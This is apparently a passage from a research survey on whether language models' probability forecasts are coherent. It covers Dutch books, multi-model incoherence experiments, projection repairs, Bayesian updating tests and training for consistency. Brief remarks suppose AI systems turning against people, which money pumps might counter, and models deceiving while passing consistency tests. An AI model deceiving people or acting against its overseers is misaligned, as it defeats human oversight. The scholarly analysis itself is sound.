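Forecasts for the joint events must agree with the forecasts for each stock. For example, the probability that the first stock falls below −1 must equal the sum of the probabilities of the four joint events in which it does. Including the joint events raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Merely showing the model two stocks also made its forecasts for each one less coherent.

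Since extra events can never lower the profit, the researchers also compared sets of equal size, each containing the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In a "linked" set, the four joint events together made up a single bin. In a "dispersed" set, each belonged to a different bin, so no bin was complete. The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones. In a similar comparison for one stock on two different days, the difference was 0.0021.

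This shows that the model's answers often break the equations that tie joint events to single ones. It doesn't show that the model makes larger errors on linked questions. A linked set gives the bettor one more equation to exploit, so the profit could rise even if the errors in the individual answers stayed the same size.

### Coherent models in an incoherent system

The two stocks are a simple case of a problem that arises when several models share the work. A system might send each part of a question to a different model, called a specialist, and combine the answers into one list. For systems that take each answer from a single specialist, Kotawala studied when the combined list is coherent if each specialist's own answers are.

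His theorem states that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole if and only if the coherent lists for the whole are exactly the combinations of coherent lists for the parts. This condition holds when no logical relation connects different specialists' questions, as with the two stocks before the joint events were added. If a relation does connect them, some list satisfies every specialist's own constraints but breaks the relation. When each specialist has its share of that list, every part is coherent but the whole is not.

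The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how often real systems fail. In one example of a bad failure, Kotawala divided the possible winners of "Largest US AI startup IPO 2026" into four categories and asked a different model about each, without mentioning the other three categories.

| Category | Model | Forecast | Nearest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
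| Infrastructure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| Model labs | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | 0.355 |
| Applications | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.295 |
| Other | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 | 0.335 |
| Total | | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Each forecast is coherent by itself because it is between 0 and 1. But a bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each category collects 0.625, pays out 0.25 and keeps 0.375.

Kotawala describes the four forecasts as individually well calibrated, but his own results cast doubt on this. If forecasts for a set of exclusive outcomes are calibrated, their totals should average 1 over many sets, even when the forecasters have different information. In 88 of the 100 similar sets he tried, the total was above 1. The models usually overestimated an outcome when given it alone. Vague categories may account for some of the excess, because a model that isn't given the alternatives could reasonably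 count a company as "infrastructure" that another model would count as "applications".

### How often mixing models fails

For his main experiment, Kotawala took negation, "and" and "or" questions from Paleka and colleagues' collection, along with sets of exclusive outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket. The same four models answered each question eight times. He averaged the answers and moved each model's forecasts for a set to the nearest coherent list, so that any later inconsistency had to come from mixing models. Then he assigned each question to a model at random. He did this four times for each of 469 question sets, which gave 1,876 assembled lists.

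Lists were incoherent 94 percent of the time for sets of exclusive outcomes, 66 percent for negation, 43 percent for "or" and 33 percent for "and". A list counted as incoherent if it was any measurable distance from coherence. For exclusive outcomes, the average straight-line distance to the nearest coherent list was 0.118. With four outcomes, that means the probabilities add up to about 0.24 above or below 1.

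The size of the failure depends on how much the models disagree. For a set of *m* exclusive outcomes, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the models' lists. Each list adds up to 1, so the average does too.
2. Choose a model at random for each outcome. The chosen price differs from the average price by a random amount, whose variance is the variance of the models' prices for that outcome.
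3. The random choices are independent, so the variance of the total is the sum of these variances. The total misses 1 by the square root of that sum, typically.
4. The nearest coherent list spreads the correction evenly, so the squared distance is the squared miss divided by *m*. On average, it equals the sum of the variances divided by *m*.

If the models' prices for each of four outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is typically about 0.1 and the total misses 1 by about 0.2. The observed average squared distance was within 7 percent of the prediction for exclusive outcomes, negation and "or". For "and", it was 17 percent below. (The last step needs a small adjustment when the correction would push a price below zero.)

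Given the first step, one remedy is to have every model answer every question, because the average of their coherent lists is coherent. But four models would then have to give four times as many answers, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

Using a single model doesn't solve the problem either. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22 and 60 percent of the distance remained, depending on the relation. In a trial on 20 sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the questions, choosing the specialists and writing their instructions. This roughly halved the average distance compared with random assignment, but all 20 lists were still incoherent.

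With stronger models, the failures were smaller but no less frequent. Kotawala repeated the test on exclusive outcomes with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-5.5's reasoning turned off. This time 97.8 percent of the lists were incoherent, slightly more than before, but their average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. The distance is more informative than the share, because almost any disagreement between models makes a list incoherent. Of the stronger models' lists, 43 percent were more than 0.05 from coherence and 26 percent were more than 0.1.

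### Repairing the assembled list

The simplest repair is projection, which replaces the list of prices with the nearest coherent one. This also improves the total Brier score in every possible world. For exclusive outcomes, projection usually subtracts the same amount from every price, such as the 0.375 in the IPO example. When several kinds of constraint apply, an algorithm projects onto each in turn, with a correction at each step, until the list satisfies them all.

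Kotawala compared projection with three fixes that rely on the models themselves: giving each specialist a web search, telling the specialists about the full set of outcomes, and asking another model to combine the answers.

| Method | Average distance from coherence | Lists still more than 0.05 away | Lists no better or worse than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.214 | 86% | – |
| Web search | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
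| Prompt describing all the outcomes | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Another model combines the answers | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Projection | 0 | 0% | 0% |

He tested the web search and the prompt on only 30 of the 100 sets. Those 30 had an average distance of 0.260 without repair, so the search made the results slightly worse overall. The worst case was a set of ranges for the world's population in mid-2027. Each specialist found estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion, which did not show how much probability to leave for the other ranges. Each gave its own range a probability of around 0.7, for a total of 2.22.

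In a separate test on all 100 sets, with a slightly different group of models, listing the alternative outcomes cut the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an instruction that the probabilities must sum to 1 reduced it only to 0.081, a difference that could be due to chance. A specialist that knows the alternatives can make a more sensible estimate, but it can't ensure the probabilities sum to 1 without knowing what the other specialists will answer. GPT-OSS-120B didn't have this problem with its 14 questions, because it answered them all itself.

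A coordinating model that could repeatedly question the specialists did much better. With GPT-5.5 in this role, all 200 final lists were coherent, but the system needed nearly seven times as many calls to the specialists. Projection needs no extra calls and takes about a millisecond.

Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favors projection, because he supplied it with the exact logical relations while the models had to work them out from the text. Many systems don't have a list of these relations. If models exchange free-form messages, someone first has to identify which of their claims are related, and Kotawala leaves that problem for future work. Most of his experiments also assigned questions at random, which real systems don't do.

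### What the repair is worth to a bettor

To measure the practical harm of incoherence, Kotawala imagined a bettor who divides a sum of money among the events in proportion to the system's forecasts. The score is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the event that happened, in units called nats. Over 1,770 bets with known outcomes, projecting the forecasts before betting improved the score by an average of 0.115 nats per bet, which raises the typical payoff by about 12 percent. Projection did not improve the score for the more coherent half of the lists, but improved it by 0.221 nats for the least coherent quarter.

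The gain nearly disappears under two betting rules that already make the forecasts coherent. With these rules, projecting first added only 0.006 nats (95 percent interval −0.003 to 0.017). For the stronger models, there was no clear gain even under the simple proportional rule, where the estimate was 0.107 nats (interval −0.12 to 0.36).

Even the 0.115 reflects more than the effect of incoherence. The largest gains were on exclusive outcomes, where a bettor who divides money in proportion to the forecasts has already scaled them to add up to 1. In the IPO example, this bettor would place 16, 29, 27 and 28 percent of the money on the four categories, while projection would place 1.5, 35.5, 29.5 and 33.5 percent. Both divisions are coherent, but projection does better if the winner comes from any of the last three categories and far worse if it comes from the first, infrastructure.

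## Whether a model's answers are the bets of a single agent

A bettor who finds two bookmakers quoting different odds on a race can sometimes bet with both and profit whichever horse wins, but this doesn't make either bookmaker irrational. A Dutch book reveals a fault in someone's prices only if that person set them all. The sure profit in the IPO example therefore shows a fault in the combined system, not in any of its four models.

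It is harder to say what a Dutch book shows about a single model. Testers usually ask each question in a new session. All the sessions use the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to text, but no session has access to the text of the others.

### One model, many sessions

One reason to treat a model's sessions as a single bettor is that users combine their answers as if they came from one adviser. Someone who asks about a merger on Monday and the company's share price on Tuesday will combine the two forecasts, and may lose money if they conflict.

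However, a prompt can give the model different information or a different role. A model told to play an optimist in one session and a pessimist in another should give different answers. Andrews therefore advises testers to fix a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and to test coherence only within that role. He still counts it as a violation if the answer changes when the tester rewords the problem. His advice also doesn't excuse GPT-OSS-120B's sensitivity to a remark about coffee, because the remark changes neither the role nor the evidence.

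The role a model is given can affect the result. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which assigning personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models' spending choices much less consistent. If a model passes in one role, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would pass in another.

Philosophers disagree about whether the believer, if there is one, is the model itself, a persona the model adopts, or an instance, meaning the model together with the text of one session. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of this dispute. They had a model reason about a case five separate times without settling on a number, then continued each piece of reasoning five times, each time asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one instance helped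 predict another's decisions, but an instance's own answers usually predicted its decisions better.

This experiment covered only two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For models like these, much of the conflict between sessions may come from instances that reached different conclusions through reasoning. A Dutch book across sessions would then be a fair criticism of the model as a source of advice, but not of the reasoning in any one session.

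Direct contradictions are harder to explain away. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeats questions many times, using only those where neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse opposite answers. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow tasks to study a particular behavior often did, including on AI safety and their own inner workings.

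### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is built in

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make a language model's separate answers fully coherent. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, relies on four premises:

1. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word. It then outputs the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
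2. In an ideally rational model, these word probabilities depend on what the words mean. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A false?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
3. The model is uncertain about likelihoods, so it spreads its probability over several answers to "How likely is A?".
4. The user asks each question in a new session.

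Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model's word probabilities reflect three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| | Weight | A | B | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. But a model that always outputs the most probable answer follows hypothesis 1 on A and on B, then gives the other two hypotheses' shared answer on "A or B", because their combined weight is 0.6. A bettor can sell the model tickets on A and B for 0.7 in total, buy a ticket on "A or B" from it for 0.3, and keep 0.4 in every world. A person with the same uncertainty would avoid this loss by reporting the weighted averages, which are coherent.

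The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model ranks three acts, A, B and C, and gives a weight of 0.4 to the order A, B, C and 0.2 each to the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a weight of 0.6. If the model will pay a little for each exchange it prefers, a trader can swap the model's C for B, then B for A, then A for C, leaving the model with the act it started with and less money, which is called a money pump.

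The word "never" in Goldstein's title depends heavily on the third premise. As he explains in a note, the first example works only if the leading hypothesis has a weight below one half. If hypothesis 1 had a weight of 0.6, a model that always chose the most probable answer would follow that hypothesis on all three questions and be coherent. If the model instead drew its answers at random, even a little uncertainty could produce a conflict.

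Goldstein doubts that a model could avoid incoherence by becoming nearly certain of its answers, because training text contains varied claims about likelihood and training discourages extreme predictions. But how certain the next word is depends on the text before it. A model that reasons before it answers can write out the three hypotheses and average them, after which "21%" may be almost the only plausible continuation, even though the training text is varied. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers from separate calls were already close to coherent. Goldstein has identified a way for incoherence to arise, but experiments are needed to find out how much of it remains in a given model.

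He accepts that his argument doesn't apply within a single conversation. Once the conversation contains the model's earlier answers of 30 percent and 40 percent, the model can answer 70 percent to the third question. On this view, each conversation could have its own coherent agent, even though the underlying model isn't one.

Such coherence wouldn't prove that the answers came from a belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a game of twenty questions in which a model has to silently choose an object and stick to it. The model could give consistent answers without ever choosing an object, as long as each new answer fit the earlier ones.

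Another reply is that a model may have coherent beliefs internally even if its outputs are incoherent. Researchers have trained classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Goldstein answers that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas a language model selects words by their probability rather than their value. He grants that a network could in principle compute the value of each act internally and set its word probabilities accordingly, but says its choices would still be incoherent. This objection again assumes the third premise, since a network that put nearly all the probability on the most valuable act would leave little uncertainty to exploit.

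Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that turned against them. This would work best on a system that kept no record of its trades. He adds that shorter conversations might be safer, because they give a model less chance to develop stable preferences.

### Whether one belief explains many answers

Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior well enough. Goldstein thinks language models may not meet this standard. He argues that human lapses look like noise or bias around an underlying set of beliefs and desires, while word probabilities already explain everything a model outputs. But a complete account of someone's neurons would not show that the person has no beliefs, and word probabilities don't by themselves explain why a model's answer to one question fits its answer to another.

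Smolin and Wilder tested that fit on 500 cases of each of three kinds: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, in separate sessions. Three questions asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

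They then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 influenced all 16 answers, with a higher number making a "yes" decision more likely. They estimated this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

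For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A stated probability can therefore be a good measure of whatever guides the model's decisions.

This is evidence for a more limited kind of consistency than de Finetti's. All 16 questions about a case concern the same event, so a model could do well on them and still give incoherent prices to A, B and "A or B". Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

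### A Dutch book over time

A forecaster whose prices are coherent at each moment can still lose money if the prices change in the wrong way. Suppose a forecaster prices E at 0.5 and A given E at 0.8, so they would pay 0.8 for a ticket on A that is refunded if E doesn't happen. But once they see E happen, they will price A at only 0.6. A bettor who knows this sells them the conditional ticket and buys it back at 0.6 if E happens. The bettor also sells them 0.2 of a ticket on E for 0.1. The forecaster then loses 0.1 whether or not E happens.

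| Bettor's deal | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sell A given E at 0.8, then buy it back at 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Sell 0.2 of a ticket on E at 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The forecaster loses 0.1 either way. In general, the sure loss is the price of E multiplied by the gap between the conditional price and the later one. If the later price is above 0.8, the bettor takes the other side of every deal. The forecaster avoids this loss only if the price of A after seeing E equals the earlier price of A given E, which is the Bayesian updating rule.

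The bettor has to know the later price in advance. This is often unrealistic with people, but a tester can find out how a model will respond to E by putting E in the prompt of a new session. The book also requires the forecaster to learn E and nothing else. A prompt that mentions E may also suggest, for example, that the user thinks E is important, and then a different price could be reasonable.

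Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models update by as much as their own probabilities imply. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favorite author. The researchers measured the odds a model gave to Jane Austen over William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned liking "social observers". In another session, they measured how much more probable the model found that remark coming from an Austen fan than from a Shakespeare fan. By Bayes' rule,

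change in log-odds = log [P(remark given Austen) / P(remark given Shakespeare)].

Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. It generally rose with model size. Imran and colleagues argue that these results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without any model of the world.

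A high correlation isn't enough to prevent a Dutch book, though, because a model that always changed its log-odds by half as much as it should would have a perfect correlation. Every model in the study changed its log-odds too little, on average by between 0.30 and 0.48 of the correct amount. At 0.30, evidence that should raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.6, as in the example above.

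The shortfall may partly reflect the method. The researchers measured the probability of an exact phrase, which is low no matter who the speaker's favorite author is, and models updated less on less probable phrases. The researchers also tested only models with at most 15 billion parameters that had not been further trained to act as assistants.

*Incoherent Beliefs and Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities models stated after seeing evidence with those they would have reached by correctly updating their earlier probabilities. It found average differences of up to 30 percent.

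### Forecasts that drift without new evidence

A coherent forecaster cannot expect their own price for an event to rise, because if they did, they should raise it now. A sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers have this property.

One experiment had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view, and recorded the probability it gave each option after every answer. The model's own answers contain no new evidence, so these probabilities should stay the same on average. With Llama 3.1 8B and a commonsense question, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given in the normal way removed most of the drift.

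The drift may come more from the unusual task than from unstable beliefs. The instructions included a sample list of mixed letters to show the format. Llama got 78 percent of the commonsense questions right when asked normally, but only 50 percent when it had to produce a list without the five starting answers. Kim and colleagues maintain that models took only the format from the sample. Even if they are right, a bettor couldn't turn this drift directly into a sure profit, because the answers in the list are not events that settle a bet.

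### Whether decisions fit the stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities could be coherent but unrelated to what it does. Pal and colleagues found that models on a betting market often bet against their own forecasts, even models that were accurate or well calibrated.

A bet in the wrong direction is a clear conflict, but most decisions also depend on what someone values. A doctor who treats a patient with a 10 percent chance of disease may just think missing the disease would be terrible. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that work without knowing what a model values.

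**The stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about the outcome.** Suppose a model gives patients in two groups the same 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group, where the disease turns out to be more common. The model's decisions then reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

**Decisions should follow the probability.** As the stated chance of disease rises, a model should shift toward actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill.

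Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that chose its acts and probabilities at random would pass the first. Passing both does not rule out deliberate deception.

The researchers gave four models 200 cases in each of four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. They asked each model for the probability of a condition in one session, and in another let it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

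All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed (Llama 4 Scout on fever). The other six results were consistent with decisions that never shift the wrong way as the stated probability rises but may not shift at all over part of the range.

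Some of the failures on the first test may arise because the model states its probability and makes its decision in separate sessions. If it reaches a slightly different view of a patient each time, its probability and its decision each reflect the evidence imperfectly. The two together would then usually predict the outcome better than either alone, so the model could fail the test without withholding anything. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation. When they estimated a model's belief from many answers instead of one, its decisions usually added little information about the outcome, at least for capable models.

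Smolin and Wilder also described the same choice in three ways. In one version, they told the model to act if the probability was above one third. In the others, they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet at odds of 2 to 1. All three imply the same cutoff for someone who maximizes the average result. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet, which could be a mistake or an aversion to risk. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, mostly used the same cutoff in all three versions.

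### Testing choices without asking for probabilities

Andrews proposes judging models by their choices alone, using theorems from economics that resemble de Finetti's. Each theorem gives a condition that a set of choices meets if and only if some consistent goal could explain them. A model that meets the condition will therefore pass every other test of the same kind of rationality on the same choices.

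The first is Afriat's theorem, which concerns spending. Suppose a shopper has $10 each day. On Monday tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and the shopper buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8 on Monday, so Monday's purchase implies that the shopper prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only $8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. A trader could buy each basket for $8 on the day the shopper didn't choose it and sell it to the shopper for $10 on the other day, making $4 in all.

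Afriat proved that choices avoid every cycle of this kind, however long, if and only if the shopper could be maximizing some fixed measure of satisfaction. To grade the size of a violation, a tester can shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the conflict disappears. Here they have to shrink to 80 percent, so the score is 0.8, where 1 is normally a pass. (Exact ties can produce a score of 1 despite a violation, and Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this.)

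In a study by Chen and colleagues that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average for consistency in choices about risk, time, food and sharing money, higher than people in similar experiments. But the study used only two goods and few budgets, which leaves less room for violations than a richer test would.

The second theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, concerns choices under uncertainty. Suppose an investor can buy claims that pay $1 in a wet year and others that pay $1 in a dry year.

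| | Price of wet claim | Price of dry claim | Wet claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, with $22 | $0.40 | $0.20 | 40 | 30 |
| Second choice, with $52 | $0.20 | $0.40 | 80 | 90 |

These choices pass Afriat's test, because the investor couldn't have afforded the second set of claims the first time. But the investor bought more of the expensive claim each time. For someone who values an extra dollar less the more they have, the first choice makes sense only if a wet year is at least twice as likely as a dry one, and the second only if a dry year is at least twice as likely as a wet one, so no single belief explains both. Echenique and Saito's condition rules out all such conflicts, so choices that meet it fit some set of probabilities combined with some way of valuing money.

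Andrews found no study that had applied this test to a language model. In related work, Mazeika and colleagues found that large models come close to maximizing expected utility, but later tests by Ajayi and colleagues found considerable incoherence.

A failure on the second test also isn't always a mistake. Tak and colleagues found that models, like many people, avoid gambles with unknown probabilities. Echenique and Saito's condition doesn't allow for this, but someone guarding against the worst case over a range of probabilities might do so on purpose. Andrews points to weaker tests that permit such caution, so a tester has to decide beforehand whether to count it as a mistake.

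## Whether coherence brings accuracy, and what training for it does

The accuracy theorem doesn't compare one forecaster with another, so it doesn't show that the more coherent of two models is more accurate. This matters to testers who check forecasts about the 2030s for coherence, because they usually hope to learn which model is more accurate. To find out whether coherent models are also accurate, researchers have to test them on events whose outcomes are already known.

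### Correlations across models

Paleka and colleagues measured how forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their Brier scores on resolved questions. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. The table gives the correlations when inconsistency is measured by guaranteed profit. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

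| Check | Forecasting sites | News | Does answering 0.5 to everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
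| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

A model that always answers 0.5 fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that such a model fails had the highest correlations with the Brier score. Hedging could explain this, because a model that keeps its answers near 0.5 does well on the other seven checks but badly on the Brier score, which weakens or reverses the correlation for those checks. The "but" check doesn't fit this pattern on the forecasting-site questions, where its correlation was only 0.20.

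The study covered eight models, some of them with two different prompts. With a dozen independent forecasters and no real link, about one correlation in twenty would be above 0.58 or below -0.58 by chance. At that sample size, the conditional check's correlation of 0.92 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.73 to 0.98, so it is probably not luck. The interval for the negation check's 0.60 is 0.04 to 0.87. Switching to the frequentist metric, which allows for noise, raises the correlation for expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions from 0.20 to 0.77, and raises the overall correlations to 0.85 and 0.66.

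These correlations could arise without any direct link between consistency and accuracy, because more capable models are likely to be both more consistent and better informed. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Those correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, a little below the overall figures for consistency.

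Whether consistency helps predict accuracy beyond what general ability already predicts depends on how closely consistency and general ability are correlated. If inconsistency and MMLU errors had a correlation of 0.9, the overall correlation of 0.62 would shrink to 0.34 among forecasters of equal general ability, but it would shrink only to 0.48 if they had a correlation of 0.5. The researchers caution that they tested too limited a set of forecasters to guarantee that the pattern will hold for future models.

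Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in their test on stock returns. When they ranked their fifteen models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because the same forecasts produced both measures. A forecaster who gives each of the four bins a probability of 0.25 and adds them up correctly scores 0.2143 on the 14 questions, whatever the stock does. One who answers 0.5 to all 14 scores 0.25. Neither knows anything about the stock, so the difference of 0.036 comes entirely from incoherence, and it is nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the fifteen models. For the most coherent models, though, incoherence adds only around a hundred-thousandth of a point to the score, so something else must explain the order among them.

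### A forecaster that corrects itself

If coherence improved accuracy directly, making a model's answers coherent should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system they call the ArbitrageForecaster. It uses an ordinary model, in this case GPT-4o mini, and answers each question in three steps:

1. It writes related questions that form one of the ten checks together with the original. For negation, it writes the opposite question.
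2. It asks the model each question separately.
3. It finds the coherent prices that give a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and reports the price for the original question.

If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the system reports 0.449 for the event.

The reported forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of that. The system combines 0.5 and 0.6 to answer the original question with about 0.55, and combines 0.6 and 0.7 to answer the first rewording with about 0.65. It can repeat the procedure on its corrected answers, but with pairs of questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts it needs, to 16 after four rounds.

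The researchers built versions of the system that used consistency checks for negation, for paraphrase, for both together, and for expected evidence. Each version became more consistent on the checks it used, and further rounds helped. The improvement was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. But consistency on other checks and forecast accuracy did not reliably improve.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better *total* score over the related questions, because the ArbitrageForecaster answers only the original question. In the example, if the event happens, moving from 0.5 to 0.449 worsens the logarithmic score on that question by 0.107. The score on the negation improves by 0.117, but the user never sees that forecast. Kotawala's repairs did improve Brier scores, but those scores covered every question in the set.

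On average, the original question can still benefit. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of *u* when asked directly, and *v* is the probability implied by its answer to the opposite question. If the system reports the midpoint *m*, and *o* is the outcome, then

(*m* − *o*)² = ½(*u* − *o*)² + ½(*v* − *o*)² − ¼(*u* − *v*)².

The ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds rather than probabilities, which gives nearly the same result unless the forecasts are extreme. If the direct forecast and the one implied by the negation are equally accurate on average and typically differ by 0.2, their midpoint improves the Brier score by 0.01. That gain would be hard to detect, and it disappears if the implied forecast's Brier score is worse by 0.02. Models may well answer an awkwardly worded negation less accurately than the original question. Averaging also can't correct a model that wrongly gives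 an event 0.8 and its negation 0.2, because the two forecasts already agree.

Dragonevskiy found that a similar repair had mixed effects on accuracy. He moved a small model's answers about 412 factual statements to the nearest coherent values and measured the share that fell on the correct side of 0.5. That share rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent for pairs that put the same statement in two formats.

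The theorem allows this because it concerns proper scores, and the share of correct answers isn't one. Suppose a model assigns a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one format and 0.40 in the other. Replacing both with their average, 0.475, improves the total Brier score from 0.5625 to 0.5513, but neither answer is now above 0.5, so neither counts as correct.

A more promising approach is to have the model consider related possibilities before it answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an entrant won a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters this way. When asked whether the first quarter of negative growth would come in the fall, the system also asked about the summer and winter. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) similarly adjusts a model's confidence in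 its answer to a factual question, based on its confidence in rival answers that it invents. Both methods make the model consider alternatives it might have ignored, which can add information that a purely arithmetical repair cannot.

### Training on outcomes

Training can change all of a model's answers at once, and the obvious thing to train on is actual outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues turned about 250,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability, and rewarded it for being right and for a good Brier score. They also added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. No part of the reward depended on whether different answers were consistent with each other.

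The trained model forecast more accurately, and the average guaranteed profit from betting against it on the 2028 consistency checks fell by 15 percent. The frequentist metric improved by only 4 percent overall. The paper's main text gives reductions of 44 and 19 percent, which don't match its detailed results. The guaranteed profit fell by 75 percent on the "and" check and by 67 percent on consequence, but rose by 46 percent on negation, so the model became less coherent on one of the simplest checks.

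Rewarding each answer separately doesn't directly train the model to make its forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1. For example, if questions with a certain wording usually resolve no, the model can improve its average score by giving all such questions lower probabilities, even when two of them are opposites.

Dragonevskiy proves a related result about models that learn to imitate text. Suppose half the authors in a collection assert a claim and half deny it. 80 percent of those who assert it write formally, and 80 percent of those who deny it write informally. A perfect imitator gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket at 0.2, sell one at 0.8 and keep 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More text doesn't help, because the imitator already predicts the authors as well as possible.

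These probabilities make sense as predictions of what an author will write. But a user's formal tone is not evidence about the answer, so a model giving advice should not change its probabilities because of it. Dragonevskiy concludes that training has to compare answers across contexts to remove this difference.

### Rewarding answers that fit together

Several researchers have proposed training of this kind. Andrews points out that the guaranteed profit can serve as a penalty even when the outcomes are unknown. Andrews and Sarkar add that a linear program calculates this profit exactly, so the training doesn't need a second model to estimate the reward. They also cite a 2026 position paper in which Itamar Pres and colleagues call for optimizing language models for self-consistency.

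Self-consistency can mean only that a model's repeated answers agree, which is weaker than coherence across related claims. Dragonevskiy describes another method by Pres and colleagues as rewarding this agreement rather than coherence. A model could earn that reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

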